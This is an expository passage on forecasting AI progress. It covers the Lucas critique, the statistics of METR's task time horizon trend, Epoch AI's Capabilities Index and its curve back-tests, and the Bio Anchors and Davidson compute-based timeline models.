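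The mix of subjects mattered more than the number of series. The best forecasts of the real economy used 46 series on prices, money, interest rates and exchange rates, with an error of 0.632. Measures of production and employment dominate the full set, so its main factor mostly repeats information already contained in those variables' own past values. For forecasting prices, the same 46 series did worse than using no factors.

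### When people react

All these methods assume that relations in past data will continue to hold. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that this assumption fails when a policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response. The argument is known as the Lucas critique.

Suppose firms hire more workers only when inflation is higher than they expected:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

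In a hypothetical economy where people have expected 2% inflation for decades, a statistician who ignores expectations finds that unemployment equals 6 − 0.5 × inflation, with an excellent fit. The government then raises inflation to 6% to cut unemployment to 3%. The policy works until people come to expect 6% inflation, and then unemployment returns to 5%. Another century of data from before the change would not have helped the statistician predict this. A model that included expectations could have predicted it, if it also had a roughly correct rule for how people form them.

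Influenza forecasters had a similar experience. Mathis and colleagues explain that the COVID-19 pandemic changed when people go to the doctor, so figures on influenza-like illness no longer measured quite the same thing. This was one reason the contest switched to hospital admissions. An AI benchmark could likewise stop reflecting general ability once companies start training their models for it.

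Central banks responded to Lucas by building structural models in which households and firms look ahead and adjust to policy. In 2010 Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak compared forecasts from a leading model of this type with statistical forecasts and the judgement-based forecasts of the Federal Reserve's staff. All three were about equally poor at predicting inflation and growth in the calm years before the 2008 financial crisis.

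Edge and Gürkaynak point out that the structural model implies this result for inflation. If a central bank acts against every rise in inflation it can foresee, the only rises left are surprises, which nobody can forecast. But a wrong model could imply the same, so they argue that forecast scores from those years are a poor test of which model is right.

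## Extending the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, and forecasters extend the line through its estimates. This is the best-known trend in AI forecasting, and extending it involves no equations for causes, not even approximate ones like those for influenza. METR changed the tasks it uses for these estimates twice in 2026.

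### From test results to a doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. People need about three seconds to pick out which of four files is a shell script, about an hour to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and about eight hours to greatly speed up a tool for testing financial trades by running it on graphics chips. The longest tasks take around 30 hours.

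METR timed skilled professionals as they attempted the tasks. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. Excluding the shortest tasks, which take seconds, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the tasks in a later, larger set had no usable human time, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

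Each AI model then attempts the tasks, usually several times each, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to each model's scores:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)ᵝ

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% task time horizon. The exponent β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that models reach 80% success on tasks about a fifth as long as h, which implies a β of about 0.86. A model with a task time horizon of one hour would then complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

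METR groups similar tasks, such as making a small crossword and a slightly larger one, into families, and gives less weight to each task in a large family. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeats the calculation on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fit mistakenly included an extra penalty term until March 2026, so the published values were not quite the best-fitting ones.

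The last step is a straight line through the logarithms of the task time horizons:

log₂ h = a + b × release date

The slope b is the number of doublings per year, and 1/b is the doubling time in years. The estimated task length rose from 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, to 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or about one every five months. METR's line, which is also fitted to the models in between, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023.

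### How METR's estimate has changed

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. Extending the trend, they expected AI to complete month-long software tasks (167 hours of human work) between late 2028 and early 2031. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in 2025.

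In January 2026 METR switched to a new set of 228 tasks, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The set includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR tested 14 models on it. The last column of this table extends each revised trend from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes to 167 hours.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Month-long tasks at the revised rate |
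|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

The faster rates came mostly from re-measuring models that METR had already tested. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The rate since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR reused its old results for models from before 2023.

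The forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks depends more on the period the record covers than on the change of tasks. With the revised tasks, starting the record in 2024 instead of 2019 makes that date 17 months earlier. Switching to the revised tasks makes it about half a year earlier when the record starts in 2023.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds tasks that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. As in January, part of any change in the measured growth rate could therefore come from the new tasks rather than the models.

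### A forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% task time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she chose a higher number because recent growth might have been faster.

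A few weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its lower end is the same as METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, so this measurement alone hardly rules out the possibility that there was no progress between the two models.

The interval is so wide because the test had few tasks left that the model couldn't solve. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Cotra reports that it completed 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. She also considered evidence from outside the test, such as AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications. In March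 she guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

The growth rate can explain most of the difference between her two forecasts. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, METR's revised trend since 2019 gives 22 hours at the end of 2026, the trend since 2023 gives 45 hours, and the trend since 2024 gives about 120 hours. METR published the two faster rates two weeks after her January forecast. Knowing which of these rates to use would have helped her much more than a more precise measurement of Opus 4.5.

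### How much a longer record would help

A simple model of growth, the random walk with drift, shows what a longer record is worth. Let y be the task time horizon counted in doublings. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift μ, plus a random shock:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

The shocks average zero and have a typical size σ. Their effects last, so after an unusually good year every later value is higher too. To forecast τ years ahead, a forecaster takes the latest value and adds τ times the average yearly growth over the record. If the record covers T years and the measurements are exact, the variance of the forecast error is

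σ² (τ + τ²/T)

The first term comes from future shocks, so past data can't reduce it. The second term comes from error in the estimated drift, and it grows with the lead time and shrinks as the record gets longer.

With seven years of data and a lead time of two years, the bracketed term is 2 + 4/7, or 2.57. An endless record would reduce it to 2, which would cut the standard error (the square root of the variance) by only 12%. With two years of data and the same lead time, the term is 4, and an endless record would cut the standard error by 29%.

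To put this in terms of task lengths, suppose σ is one doubling a year. The table gives the factor by which the forecast is typically too high or too low:

| Years of record | Two years ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 18 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| 14 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| No limit | 2.7 | 4.7 |

Testing more models from the same years barely improves the estimate of the drift. Average yearly growth is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years. The values in between cancel out, so seven years of monthly results give the same estimate as seven years of annual ones.

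More tasks do help, because the measurements are noisy. The interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.93 doublings. This error affects both the forecast's starting point and the estimated drift. With seven years of data and a lead time of two years, it adds 0.93² × (1 + 2/7)², or about 1.4, to the variance of 2.6. Removing the measurement noise would cut the forecast's standard error by a fifth, from 2.0 doublings to 1.6. An endless record of equally noisy measurements would reduce it by less. Testing more models can also average out some of the noise, but they are all tested on the same tasks, so they share part of the error.

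By fitting a straight line, METR instead assumes that each shock is a temporary departure from the trend, so a model that is ahead of the trend is little help in predicting later ones. On that assumption, every extra model makes the estimate of the slope more precise, and the forecast is more certain than the table suggests. With so few years of data, METR's results alone aren't enough to firmly settle which assumption is better.

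Both methods assume a constant growth rate. If growth sped up from one doubling every 196 days to one every 131, a forecaster who kept using the slower rate would underestimate task length after two years by 1.9 doublings, or a factor of 3.6. Discarding the first five of seven years of data raises the standard error in the example by only 0.4 doublings. A short record is better if the rate has changed, but the forecaster has to judge whether it has from a few years of noisy data.

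### Back-tests on other technologies

The formula has a good record outside AI. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected the costs of 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For each past year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost in every later year with data. They made 6,391 forecasts this way, up to 20 years ahead.

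The forecast errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts. The formula fit better once Farmer and Lafond allowed for shocks that partly carry over into the next year, which make errors larger at long lead times. The random walk also gave more accurate forecasts on average than a straight line with temporary deviations, especially for the near future. This is some reason to prefer the wider uncertainty in the table above to what METR's straight line implies.

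Farmer and Lafond's data include trend breaks, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. However, they chose the 53 technologies using the whole record, and the 13 they dropped included nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out, so the results probably make the forecasts look slightly more accurate than they would have been. Farmer and Lafond report that removing various parts of the data hardly changed the basic findings.

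A short record also makes σ uncertain. With five yearly changes, the squared error divided by the forecaster's estimate of σ² is, on average, twice what it would be if σ were known. More frequent results help with this, because forecasters can estimate σ from the sizes of many small changes within a few years, provided that measurement noise doesn't swamp them. Those changes still give little information about the drift.

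Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. If the task time horizon followed the same pattern, a doubling time of seven months would imply a σ of about 1.3 doublings a year, and the errors in the table above would be too small. This inference is doubtful because it extrapolates beyond the sample, in which even the fastest technology, DNA sequencing, took about ten months to halve in cost. All 53 records are also of costs or prices, which have natural units, while METR had to construct its scale.

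Forecasts might improve if they included a cause of progress, and the standard candidate is experience. Wright's law relates cost to the total number of units ever produced, instead of to the date. Farmer and Lafond cite an earlier comparison in which forecasts based on experience and forecasts based on the date were about equally accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

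When production grows steadily, total production and the date rise together, so a curve fitted to either gives nearly the same forecast. For the same reason, adding computing power to a forecast of AI progress might not improve it much as long as computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. The extra variable would become valuable if that growth slowed, because a plain time trend cannot account for the change.

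### Whether human time measures difficulty

To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, METR's assumption is close to correct. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

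Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the new curves were just fitting noise by repeatedly withholding about a fifth of the task families and predicting the results on them. The new curves beat a METR-style curve on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with time horizons of 2–15 minutes, and the two kinds of curve are nearly the same for the strongest models.

The trend since 2023 starts with models from GPT-4's generation, which fall in the problem range. For example, if GPT-4's task time horizon were really 7 minutes instead of 3.5, the average doubling time between it and Opus 4.5 would be 5.9 months instead of 5. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their method doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the estimates to rise smoothly over time.

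They also found that repeated attempts at the same task are less informative than they look. If attempts were independent, a model should have passed every attempt at a task or failed every one in about 60% of cases, but it did so in 83%. When a model has already failed a task ten times, an eleventh attempt adds almost no information, so the money is better spent on new tasks.

One of their statistical models also gives each AI model an ability score that isn't expressed in hours. When they rescaled these scores to METR's units, the results were almost identical to METR's published estimates. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability on these tasks even if "hours" isn't quite the right unit. This supports the past trend more than it supports a forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks by a certain date, because such a forecast depends on the unit.

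The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that errors in them could shift every task time horizon by a factor of 2.3 but barely affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler also found that counting the people who tried and failed would raise the estimates by 28–47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals around the estimates by 14%.

Kwa and colleagues had already found a larger difference between groups of people. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. A model that matches a contractor on a day-long task may therefore be doing work that a maintainer could finish in an hour or two.

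When growth is this fast, an error in the estimated length of tasks AI can complete shifts the forecast date of a milestone fairly little. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by about five months if the doubling time is 131 days. The same error matters much more to an employer who wants to know what a model can do today.

### What further data would fix

The most obvious need is for long tasks with measured human times. When METR doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimated times for the rest. Timing the same people on short and long tasks would also show whether stronger people attempted the harder ones. ErnestScribbler could not rule out this error, which could distort the doubling time.

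The tasks also need more variety. In *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025), shash42 counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then mattered most, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's estimate substantially. Most were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning tasks, which AI companies train their models to do. More tasks of the same two kinds would narrow the interval without showing whether the trend holds for other work. METR has some evidence that it does. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier, less structured tasks but improved on them at a similar rate.

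More data from the present range can't determine the shape of the curve beyond it. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's results. They matched past results about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly. Nguyen and Fithian add that beyond 30 hours, difficulty need not keep rising steadily with the time a task takes humans. If difficulty levels off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, task time horizons could rise sharply after a modest improvement in AI models. If it rises more steeply, time horizons could stall while the models keep improving.

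Cotra suggests that an AI system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of almost any size by splitting them up and keeping good records. A one-hour task, such as finding a bug, is hard to divide among several people, but a year-long project usually consists of many smaller jobs. She thinks this approach probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task. She also mentions a colleague's proposal to measure how long a whole team would need, since that may be a better guide to difficulty than the time one person would take.

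METR stopped adding models to the old chart after Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026, and in its November update it tried to extend the scale. Newsroom America describes continued exponential improvement in some abilities and much weaker results where success depends on judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Because the models haven't succeeded at this so far, there is no trend to extrapolate yet, and collecting more coding results won't change that.

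## Choosing a curve for the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR needs new tasks whenever AI models solve most of the old ones. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, avoids this problem because harder benchmarks can replace easier ones. In 2026 Epoch AI tested which kind of curve best predicts the index.

### Thirty-eight benchmarks on one scale

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each AI model m an ability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

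score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, so a small gain in ability raises the score a lot.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the first has a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 73% on the first benchmark, so its ability is 1. Model Y scores 50% on the first, so its ability is 0, and 12% on the second, so the second benchmark's difficulty is 2. Model Z takes only the second benchmark and scores 50%, so its ability is 2. Z is therefore 1 unit ahead of X, although they have no benchmark in common.

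The researchers estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary. The published ECI uses a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

This equation is an observation operator, but the ECI has no equations for how ability changes over time. To make a forecast, someone has to choose a curve and draw it through the abilities.

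A single benchmark can compare models only within a limited range of ability. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor, GPT, would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Combining benchmarks gives a longer record and also seems to measure something more general. The combined ability estimate explained 85% of the variation in METR's task time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to check.

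The result doesn't depend much on any one benchmark. When the researchers repeatedly left out a random selection of benchmarks, the estimated growth rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases. But splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, so the index has the same weakness as economic forecasts that count near-copies of one indicator separately.

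With all the benchmarks included, the ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year. Extending that trend gives an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. On the ECI's scale, the trend is roughly 13 points a year and the forecast is a score of about 190. The paper converts this forecast to a task time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

As with METR's trend, the forecast depends on the starting year. The main forecast uses models released since 2023. Adding the sparser data from earlier years reduces the growth rate to 0.42 units a year and lowers the 2028 forecast by roughly one year's progress, to about 3.8.

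### The trend break in 2024

A single straight line may be the wrong shape for the index. Epoch AI fitted a bent line to the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit bends on 8 April 2024, when growth rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The bent line beat a straight one by 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 on two standard measures that penalise extra parameters.

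The size and date of the speed-up are uncertain because there are so few models. Resampling the data gave a speed-up of 1.3 to 3.1 times and dated it to between March 2023 and August 2024. All of those dates fall before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

This is weak evidence that something else caused the acceleration, because a jump in scores in September 2024 would produce roughly the same early bend. A bent line can't jump, so if scores jumped and then grew faster, the best-fitting bent line would have to turn upwards before September to reach the new level. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. When the first reasoning models were released, the reasoning line was almost 5 points above the non-reasoning line. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early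 February 2024.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tested how soon forecasters could notice such a change. In simulated records, its method usually detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months, but the method reported an acceleration in 38% of the records that had none. Noise in the benchmark results affected the detection delay more than the size of the acceleration did, so more precise results would help forecasters notice an acceleration sooner.

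### Eight curves and four measures

Growth can speed up in ways other than a bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves. In the formulas below, y is the measure, t is the time in years, and the other letters are numbers to estimate from the data.

| Curve | Formula | How the measure grows |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | At a constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | At a different level and rate for each type of model |
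| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend | At a rate that may change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Faster over time, but only slightly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | At a rate that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | At a rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | At a rate that rises by the same percentage each year |
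| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Towards infinity at the date t₀ |

The first two measures were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's task time horizon. The third was an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and the fourth was an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI built the last two with an equation much like the ECI's, but mostly from results on individual questions.

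Epoch AI back-tested the curves by fitting each one to the early part of a record and predicting the later results. It then added the next result, refitted every curve and predicted again. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI measured errors at several lead times up to a year, with six months as the main one. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly to keep a burst of releases from looking like faster progress, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

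Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the task time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML V2, a single line for all models predicted best.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration because it allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup companies have not focused on in training. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily go undetected. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics. Companies can train models on such tasks with automatic rewards because a computer can check the answers, so progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

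Several of the accelerating curves did almost as well as the split. Epoch AI checked this by leaving out parts of the data and counting how often another curve did better than the split. It concluded that the data could not determine a precise growth rate.

A six-month test is unlikely to distinguish these curves. Suppose one forecaster expects the ECI to rise by a constant 14 points a year, and another expects the annual rate to start at 14 points and increase steadily, by 2 points each year. Their forecasts differ by a quarter of a point after six months and by 9 points after three years. Individual record-setting models often score a point or two away from the line, so a quarter-point difference is too small to detect.

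The piecewise line has as many parameters as the reasoning split, but its date of change has to be estimated from the scores alone. The split also uses each model's type. On three of the four measures, this information improved predictions more than any of the more flexible curves did.

The split is still far from a structural model. Around the same time, companies began using more computing power when models answer questions, training models more heavily with reinforcement learning, and having them write out their reasoning. The label "reasoning model" covers all three changes, so the back-test can't show how much each contributed.

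### When the split would have helped

Epoch AI chose the split after the break was visible. In August 2024 there were no reasoning models to fit a second line to, so the split could not have improved a forecast. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a forecaster who extended the existing trend at the start of September 2024 would have underestimated progress over the following year. To do better, the forecaster would have needed to know that a new kind of model was coming and how much it would raise scores.

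The scores Epoch AI published in September 2026 allow a rough check of how soon after the break the split becomes useful. The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted for 9 June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162. The single line is fitted to every record-setting model since GPT-4, and the other line only to the reasoning models among them.

| Latest model included | Single line | Reasoning models only |
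|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 149 | 177 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 153 | 163 |
| o3, April 2025 | 156 | 164 |

In December 2024 the second line was fitted to only two models, and its forecast was too high by as much as the single line's was too low. Adding a third model brought the forecast within a point of the actual result, 14 months ahead. Some of that accuracy must be luck, because a single point can greatly change a line fitted to three. The calculation also uses scores that Epoch AI estimated later, with benchmarks that did not exist in early 2025. Still, a forecaster who treated reasoning models as a separate group would have made accurate forecasts again much sooner after the break than one who kept averaging over the whole record.

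The split between reasoning models and other models no longer adds information, because Epoch AI now counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model. The current forecast is therefore a straight line that starts in September 2024. If the trend breaks again, forecasters will need either a new fact about how models are built or enough new results to detect the change from the results alone.

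Epoch AI's line has already had one real test. Using data from 1 September 2026, it predicted that a record-setting model on 12 November would score 168, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 166, close to the line. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174 in November, according to Globaia, which charts the index. That score is at the top of the range and about five months ahead of the trend.

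This could be the start of another break, but the index had just changed. In early November, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) introduced a new way to estimate the scores and their uncertainty. Globaia notes that updates to the index can move earlier scores by a few points, so part of the 6-point gap may come from the change in method.

### Does one point always mean the same amount of progress?

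All these comparisons of growth rates assume that every point on the ECI represents the same amount of ability. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, so a claim that AI is accelerating may depend on the scale.

METR's task time horizons rise in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, but curve sharply upwards when plotted in hours. Lewis points out that if each extra hour meant the same gain in ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI before it. Few people believe that, but we can't tell from the data alone which scale is right.

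The ECI gets its units from the S-shaped curve. For a benchmark with a slope of 1, an improvement from 90% to 97% is worth 1.28 units, and one from 50% to 60% is worth 0.41. If scores rose in a straight line with ability, the improvement from 50% to 60% would be worth more. In the original paper, a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the benchmark results about as well as the S-shaped curve.

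Lewis considers the curve's exact shape a minor problem, because any reasonable choice would produce much the same broad trend. His main worry is that the method assumes the same shape for every benchmark while the mix of benchmarks keeps changing. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. If the mix shifted towards these strengths, the index could accelerate even if general ability did not.

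Lewis found some signs of this. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. METR's task set also combines a group of very short tasks with a group of longer ones, and progress seems to speed up at about the point where models move from the short tasks to the longer ones. WeirdML V2, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply. If he is right, the agreement between the ECI and METR is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures share the same flaw.

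Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really be sharper, in which case the ECI's slope parameter already corrects for this. He also did not re-estimate the index from only the older or only the newer benchmarks, and he warns that doing so would leave so little data that noise might hide a real acceleration.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared abilities estimated from benchmarks that AI companies report in their announcements with abilities estimated from benchmarks they don't report. The reported benchmarks gave scores only 0.12 units higher, less than three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison used only benchmarks created since 2024, so it can't show whether the arrival of those benchmarks caused the break.

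The best reply to Lewis is that a forecast can be useful without equal units. Epoch AI's prediction of 168 for 12 November could be right or wrong whatever a point means, and a forecast of when a model will reach a given score is measured in days, which are equal units. Relabelling the scale also can't remove every difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI released two months after o1, scored 5 points lower than o1, and any scale that keeps the models in the same order would still put o1 ahead.

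This reply defends the forecasts of scores and the finding that the two types of model differed, but not the claim that reasoning models improve "two to three times as fast", which requires equal units. It also fails if the mix of benchmarks changes, because even the models' ranking depends on the mix. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

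When ECMWF's forecast scores seemed to stall, it compared them with the scores of a system it had left unchanged. Similarly, testing models from before and after 2024 on a fixed set of benchmarks could show whether the acceleration in the ECI remains when the tests stay the same. The set would have to be easy enough for models from 2023 to answer some of the questions and hard enough that today's models still miss some, and few benchmarks cover that range.

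## The Bio Anchors forecast and its wrong parameter

Unlike the curves fitted to METR's results and to the ECI, an older forecast includes causes of progress. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation AI developers could afford each year and compares it with how much they would need for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Forecasters call the model Bio Anchors because it uses the human brain and its evolution to estimate the computation needed.

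Cotra's median date was about 2050. Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors* (2022), also gives her forecast of a 10% chance by 2031 and an almost 80% chance by 2100. When she published the draft, Cotra warned that many of the inputs were not well established.

### How the model works

The supply side multiplies three quantities:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

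Cotra assumed that from 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years, until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output, and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Under these two assumptions, the computation used in the largest run would grow about 1.9-fold each year until spending reached that limit. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years.

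On the demand side, nobody knows how much computation transformative AI requires, so Cotra used six rough guesses and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | What the estimate is based on | Median number of operations, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes while growing up, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short tasks | Training a network as powerful as a brain on tasks lasting seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
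| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium tasks | The same brain-like network, on tasks lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long tasks | The same network, on tasks lasting up to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems computed over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low, according to Epoch AI's guide to the model. Each anchor is a wide range around its median. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the combined distribution that falls at or below the effective compute reached by then.

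GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the medium anchor was more than 100 billion times as many. The high and low anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the medium one barely changes the median date, even though some of the anchors look strange. The evolution anchor, for example, consists almost entirely of computation by nematode worms.

### What Davidson added

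In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on the speed of AI research. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds this effect. It gets the computation requirement by the same method as Cotra's and divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the tasks, which speeds up research and raises effective compute again. In the model, investment also jumps once companies see how much money advanced AI could make.

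Algorithmic progress therefore has a cause in this model. Each doubling of research input gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency:

yearly gain in efficiency = (yearly growth in research input)^1.25

Davidson's original settings had research input growing by a little under 20% a year, which gives a gain of about 25%. His central estimate was that AI would need 10,000 times more effective compute to do all economically valuable tasks than to do 20% of them. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) reports that he expected AI to cross that gap in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

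### The check against measured growth

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's settings with Epoch AI's measurements of how AI development had gone. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) uses that comparison to explain why Cotra's date now looks about twenty years too late. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, an AI Futures Project scenario that forecasts an early arrival of human-level AI, so he has some stake in the conclusion that the structure of such models is sound and only the date was late.

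By his account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figures give 10.7-fold. They came close on spending and on the price of computation. They didn't account for training runs getting longer, so computation grew somewhat faster than they expected. Their largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to grow 30% a year. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 200% a year, or threefold.

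If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the time it takes to grow by a factor D is

years = log D / log g

For six orders of magnitude, D is a million. Correcting the two errors one at a time shows how much each matters:

| Growth rates used | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 10.8 |
| Computation corrected | 4.6-fold | 9.0 |
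| Algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 6.5 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 5.8 |

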